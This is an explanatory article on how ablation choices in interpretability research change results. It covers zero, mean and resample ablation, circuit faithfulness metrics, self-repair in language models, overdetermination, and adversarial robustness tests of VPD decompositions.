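| Replacement | New value | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −11 |
| Mean | 10 | −1 |
| A "John" prompt | 9 | −2 |

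The effect measured by zero ablation includes the constant 10 that the head contributes on every prompt. Mean ablation and resampling measure only what differs between prompts. Resampling has twice the effect of mean ablation because it supplies evidence for the wrong name, while the mean supplies no evidence for either name.

This head also never outputs zero, so the later layers were not trained with that value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a part's activation, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. But the model may never produce the mean either. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre, which never occurs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025)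 repeats two more objections, that mean ablation can change performance unpredictably and that it removes variation the model may depend on. The paper still uses mean ablation, partly because a stricter test was much harder to pass.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes finding the replacement by training. The method uses the constant that gives the model the lowest loss, so it raises the loss no more than zero, the mean or resampling would. For the head above, with a squared error on the output, that constant is 10. Less of the measured effect is then due to an unsuitable replacement, but each part needs a separate optimisation.

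### Removing weights instead

Ablating weights avoids this choice, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out. A subcomponent that reads direction V and writes direction U adds U(V · a) to the output of its matrix, where a is the incoming activation. Subtracting the subcomponent from the weights removes this term.

However, this is the same as setting V · a to zero, so weight ablation shares a weakness of zero ablation when a subcomponent contributes about the same amount on every input. For example, on the prompt with an opening angle bracket, the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. In the part of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues kept for this prediction, the last attention layer writes its output through three subcomponents. Removing two of them lowered the probability only to 0.498, while removing the third practically destroyed the prediction. They think the third mainly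 keeps activations at their usual size and does no sophisticated computation. The ablation effect alone can't distinguish such a subcomponent from one that carries information about the bracket.

Weight ablation also puts the network in a state it was never in during training, when all its weights were at full strength. If the output barely changes, that is good evidence that the network didn't need the ablated part. A large change is harder to interpret, because the later layers may have failed just because the activations were unfamiliar.

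### Different scores for the same circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much these choices affect results for published circuits. Their main case was the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with a name. Its discoverers had replaced activations outside the circuit with their means and found that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

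Miller and colleagues got lower scores when they replaced activations with resampled values than when they used the mean. Ablating the connections between parts gave much higher scores than ablating whole parts. The score fell when they ablated at every word instead of only at the positions the circuit leaves out. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0% and others above 100%. The version closest to the hypothesis of the circuit's discoverers, which ablates connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

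The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 1 on one prompt and 9 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 8. Averaging first gives 5 for both, a score of 100%. Dividing the circuit's difference by the model's on each prompt first gives 200% and 89%, an average of 144%. Dividing first also gave substantially higher results for the real circuit. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's logit difference on them was close to zero.

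The reason is clearer in a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only positional information, which is the same for every string. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection seems essential.

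Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit as the connections needed under zero ablation, then tested three search methods based on resampling. None of the methods fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues used resampling to define the correct circuit as well, all three methods recovered it perfectly, including one that uses only a first-order gradient estimate. In this small model, the mismatch between the two kinds of ablation caused errors that researchers might easily have blamed on the gradient.

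Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts defines a task only when the researcher also specifies the ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) follows this advice by measuring the effects of the same sets of attention heads under removal and under patches in both directions.

### When later layers compensate

An ablation also changes what the rest of the network does. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the score of the model's top answer, excluding anything it contributes through later layers. The total effect is how much that score changes when they resample the layer's output and let the later layers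 respond.

They expected the total effect to be at least as large, since an ablation should also disrupt the layers that depend on the missing output, but it was smaller for most layers and prompts. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

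This model had such backups even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout was an earlier explanation for such backups. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding that a part is unimportant because ablating it has a small effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same phenomenon for single attention heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. They attribute possibly 30% of it to the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. If an ablation shortens the stream, so that S falls to S′, normalisation amplifies everything that is left:

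change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the right word has a score of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5 directly. If S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the score by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, less than half the head's contribution. If the ratio is 1.05, the score rises by 0.225, although the head was supporting the right word. Rushing and Nanda observed such increases when they zero-ablated a head in Pythia-160M. The ratio also depends on what replaces the head's output. For another head in that model, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the words where the head had the largest direct effect with resampling, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero.

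Part of the compensation may be the loss of a correction that happens in every run. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. The correction grows with the strength of the previous layer's output. If a layer writes 1 and the next subtracts 0.2, removing the first layer also removes the correction, so the total changes by 0.8 rather than 1.

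A gradient attribution includes a proportional correction like this one, since a small reduction in the first layer's output already reduces the correction. It can miss a backup that starts only after a large loss. Suppose the output is x + ReLU(0.8 − x) and x is 1. The backup is inactive, so the gradient attribution is 1. Removing x activates the backup and lowers the output from 1 to 0.8, so the attribution is five times the effect of the ablation. The attribution badly predicts what happens without x, but it correctly describes what x contributed in the intact network, because x supplied the whole output there.

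### Two sufficient causes

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined if it has several causes and any one would have been enough. Mueller uses a classic example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have broken with either rock alone, so removing one rock at a time suggests that neither broke it.

Backups are a slightly different case, known as preemption. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's never hits the bottle, but it would have if Suzy had missed. Researchers who have already identified the first cause in a network can ablate it and see which part takes over. With overdetermination, they have no first cause to start from, so they may need to search over sets of parts.

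Mueller therefore recommends also adding a part's activation on inputs where it is normally absent. This can reveal such parts in the same way as patching a clean activation into a corrupted run.

Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of the same effect usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. The attention scores that Edin and colleagues later studied are a partial counterexample, because removing the two largest together had a greater effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

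Random combinations of ablations can show that at least one of two redundant parts is necessary, but not which one. Suppose subcomponents A and B can each produce an output of 1, and the network caps their sum at 1. If SPD gives A an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0, every permitted mask leaves the output at 1. Swapping the two values works equally well and has the same importance penalty, so which assignment SPD learns may depend on chance. A can therefore have an importance of 1 even though removing it alone wouldn't change the output, and B can have an importance of 0 even though it was active.

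Measuring only the final output can also miss intermediate steps. In a second example from Mueller, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller applied this idea to a known circuit for continuing numbered lists in a small Pythia model. Measuring effects on an intermediate feature, instead of on the predicted number, revealed earlier features, for individual numbers and number sequences, that were missing from the original circuit.

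### Adversarial tests of VPD

Bushnaq and colleagues used the sentence "The princess lost her crown" to test how far different ablations can mislead. After "lost", their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They froze the subcomponents of the finished VPD decomposition. Then, with each of three kinds of masks, they learned new importances for this one prediction, keeping as few subcomponents as possible while making "her" likely. In the table, "kept parts only" means running the model on just the subcomponents that remained.

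| Masks used for pruning | Subcomponents kept | "her", kept parts only | "her", random masks | "her", adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importances only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | – | – | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents look like a neat explanation. Four carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. They also work on "The lady lost her crown", again with a probability of 0.895, but random masks reduce the probability to 0.275.

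The six outperform the full model, which should make us suspicious. The rest of the model also promotes other words, so removing it removes the competition. When adversarial masks leave the six intact but restore whichever other subcomponents do the most harm, "her" almost disappears. The six are enough to produce the word on their own, but they don't account for how the full model suppresses other predictions. Even the 150 are incomplete, since adversarial masks still lower the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443.

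One objection is that this adversary attacked only one prompt, so it could exploit accidental interference on that prompt, which Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to count as a defect. Their bracket example is more convincing because it includes an ordinary ablation of the intact model. When they removed the subcomponents through which the second attention layer writes its output at the relevant position, the probability of the closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. They then removed the same subcomponents from a pruned graph of 158 subcomponents. When they ran only the rest of the graph, the probability was still about 1.000, as if the layer didn't matter. With adversarial masks it was 0.021, close to the 0.015 for the intact model.

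To test the decomposition as a whole, they searched for one set of masks that would most damage the model's output on 128 texts at once. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model after different numbers of search steps.

| Search steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

With random masks the divergence was 0.24. A value of 0.83 means that the words the original model expects become less probable by a factor of about 2.3, on a geometric average. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the last two results are much worse than uniform guessing. The same masks did this to 128 texts together, so the effect is unlikely to be noise specific to one text, though applying the masks to new texts would be a better test. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge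 that the decomposition is less robust than they would like. An otherwise identical run without adversarial training did much worse when the masks removed most of each unneeded subcomponent, so the training did help.

### How much robustness is enough?

The main reason to demand robustness is so that explanations can be combined. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains the prediction of "her" on one prompt, and another set explains the closing bracket on a second prompt. If we run the model with both sets together, it should still make both predictions. If the bracket subcomponents disrupt the prediction of "her", the two explanations don't jointly explain the model's behavior on both prompts. Robustness to every combination of unneeded parts would prevent this.

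But demanding complete robustness can make a good explanation uselessly long. In the earlier example of 1,000 unneeded subcomponents with small opposing effects, an adversary could shift the output by 5. To reduce that shift to 0.5, the decomposition would have to mark 900 of them as needed, even though their effects nearly cancel under almost any mask a researcher would use.

Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to require. They suggest starting from the ablations someone might actually perform. For example, if a researcher removes subcomponents that matter only for biology, the model should behave as before on other subjects. A failure on one unrelated sentence, however, would do little harm.

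VPD's test is also stricter than this purpose requires, because it ablates subcomponents separately even if they belong to the same larger component. A researcher who removes whole components will never remove only part of one.

Another approach is to search for the worst inputs instead of the worst masks. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) does this for three published circuits. It keeps resample ablation fixed and looks for the prompts on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. It argues for reporting a circuit's worst cases as well as its average. The two searches can find different failures, because a mask that has little effect on the output on average may change it greatly on a few prompts.

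### The cost of testing more combinations

All these tests take many runs of the network. Each VPD training step runs the model once intact, once with random masks and three times with adversarial ones. Over 400,000 steps with 64 texts each, that comes to about 102 million ablated runs on single texts, yet training still tries practically none of the possible combinations. Pruning the model to the 150 subcomponents that explain "her" in one sentence took 2,000 optimisation steps, each with a random mask and a four-step adversarial search, or about 10,000 runs in total.

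Training can also exploit an ablation test that covers too few combinations of subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues say that if the training loss included a test of reconstruction from the important subcomponents alone, it would be trivial to get an almost perfect score. That score would then be little evidence about the original model.

They saw something similar with transcoders, which replace each MLP layer with a learned, sparser substitute. Some transcoders were trained on the original model's activations. Replacing all four MLP layers with these raised the prediction loss by as little as 0.18 when each transcoder received the original activations, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when each received activations already altered by the earlier ones. VPD, which trains on a wide variety of partial ablations, raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 whichever way they tested it.

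### Comparing the two kinds of error

In the earlier sigmoid network with two components, the gradient estimate for removing one of them was about 29 times too small, and repeating the calculation gives the same error. Ablating that component alone gives the exact effect of removing it, but doesn't show that removing both components has a far larger effect.

This difference matters in training because an attribution objective can fall while the true effects stay the same, whereas an ablation loss can fall only if the outputs improve under the masks that training tries. The remaining failures are therefore among masks it tries rarely or never. One ablation is enough to expose an error in an attribution, but finding what an ablation missed requires knowing which other ablation to run.
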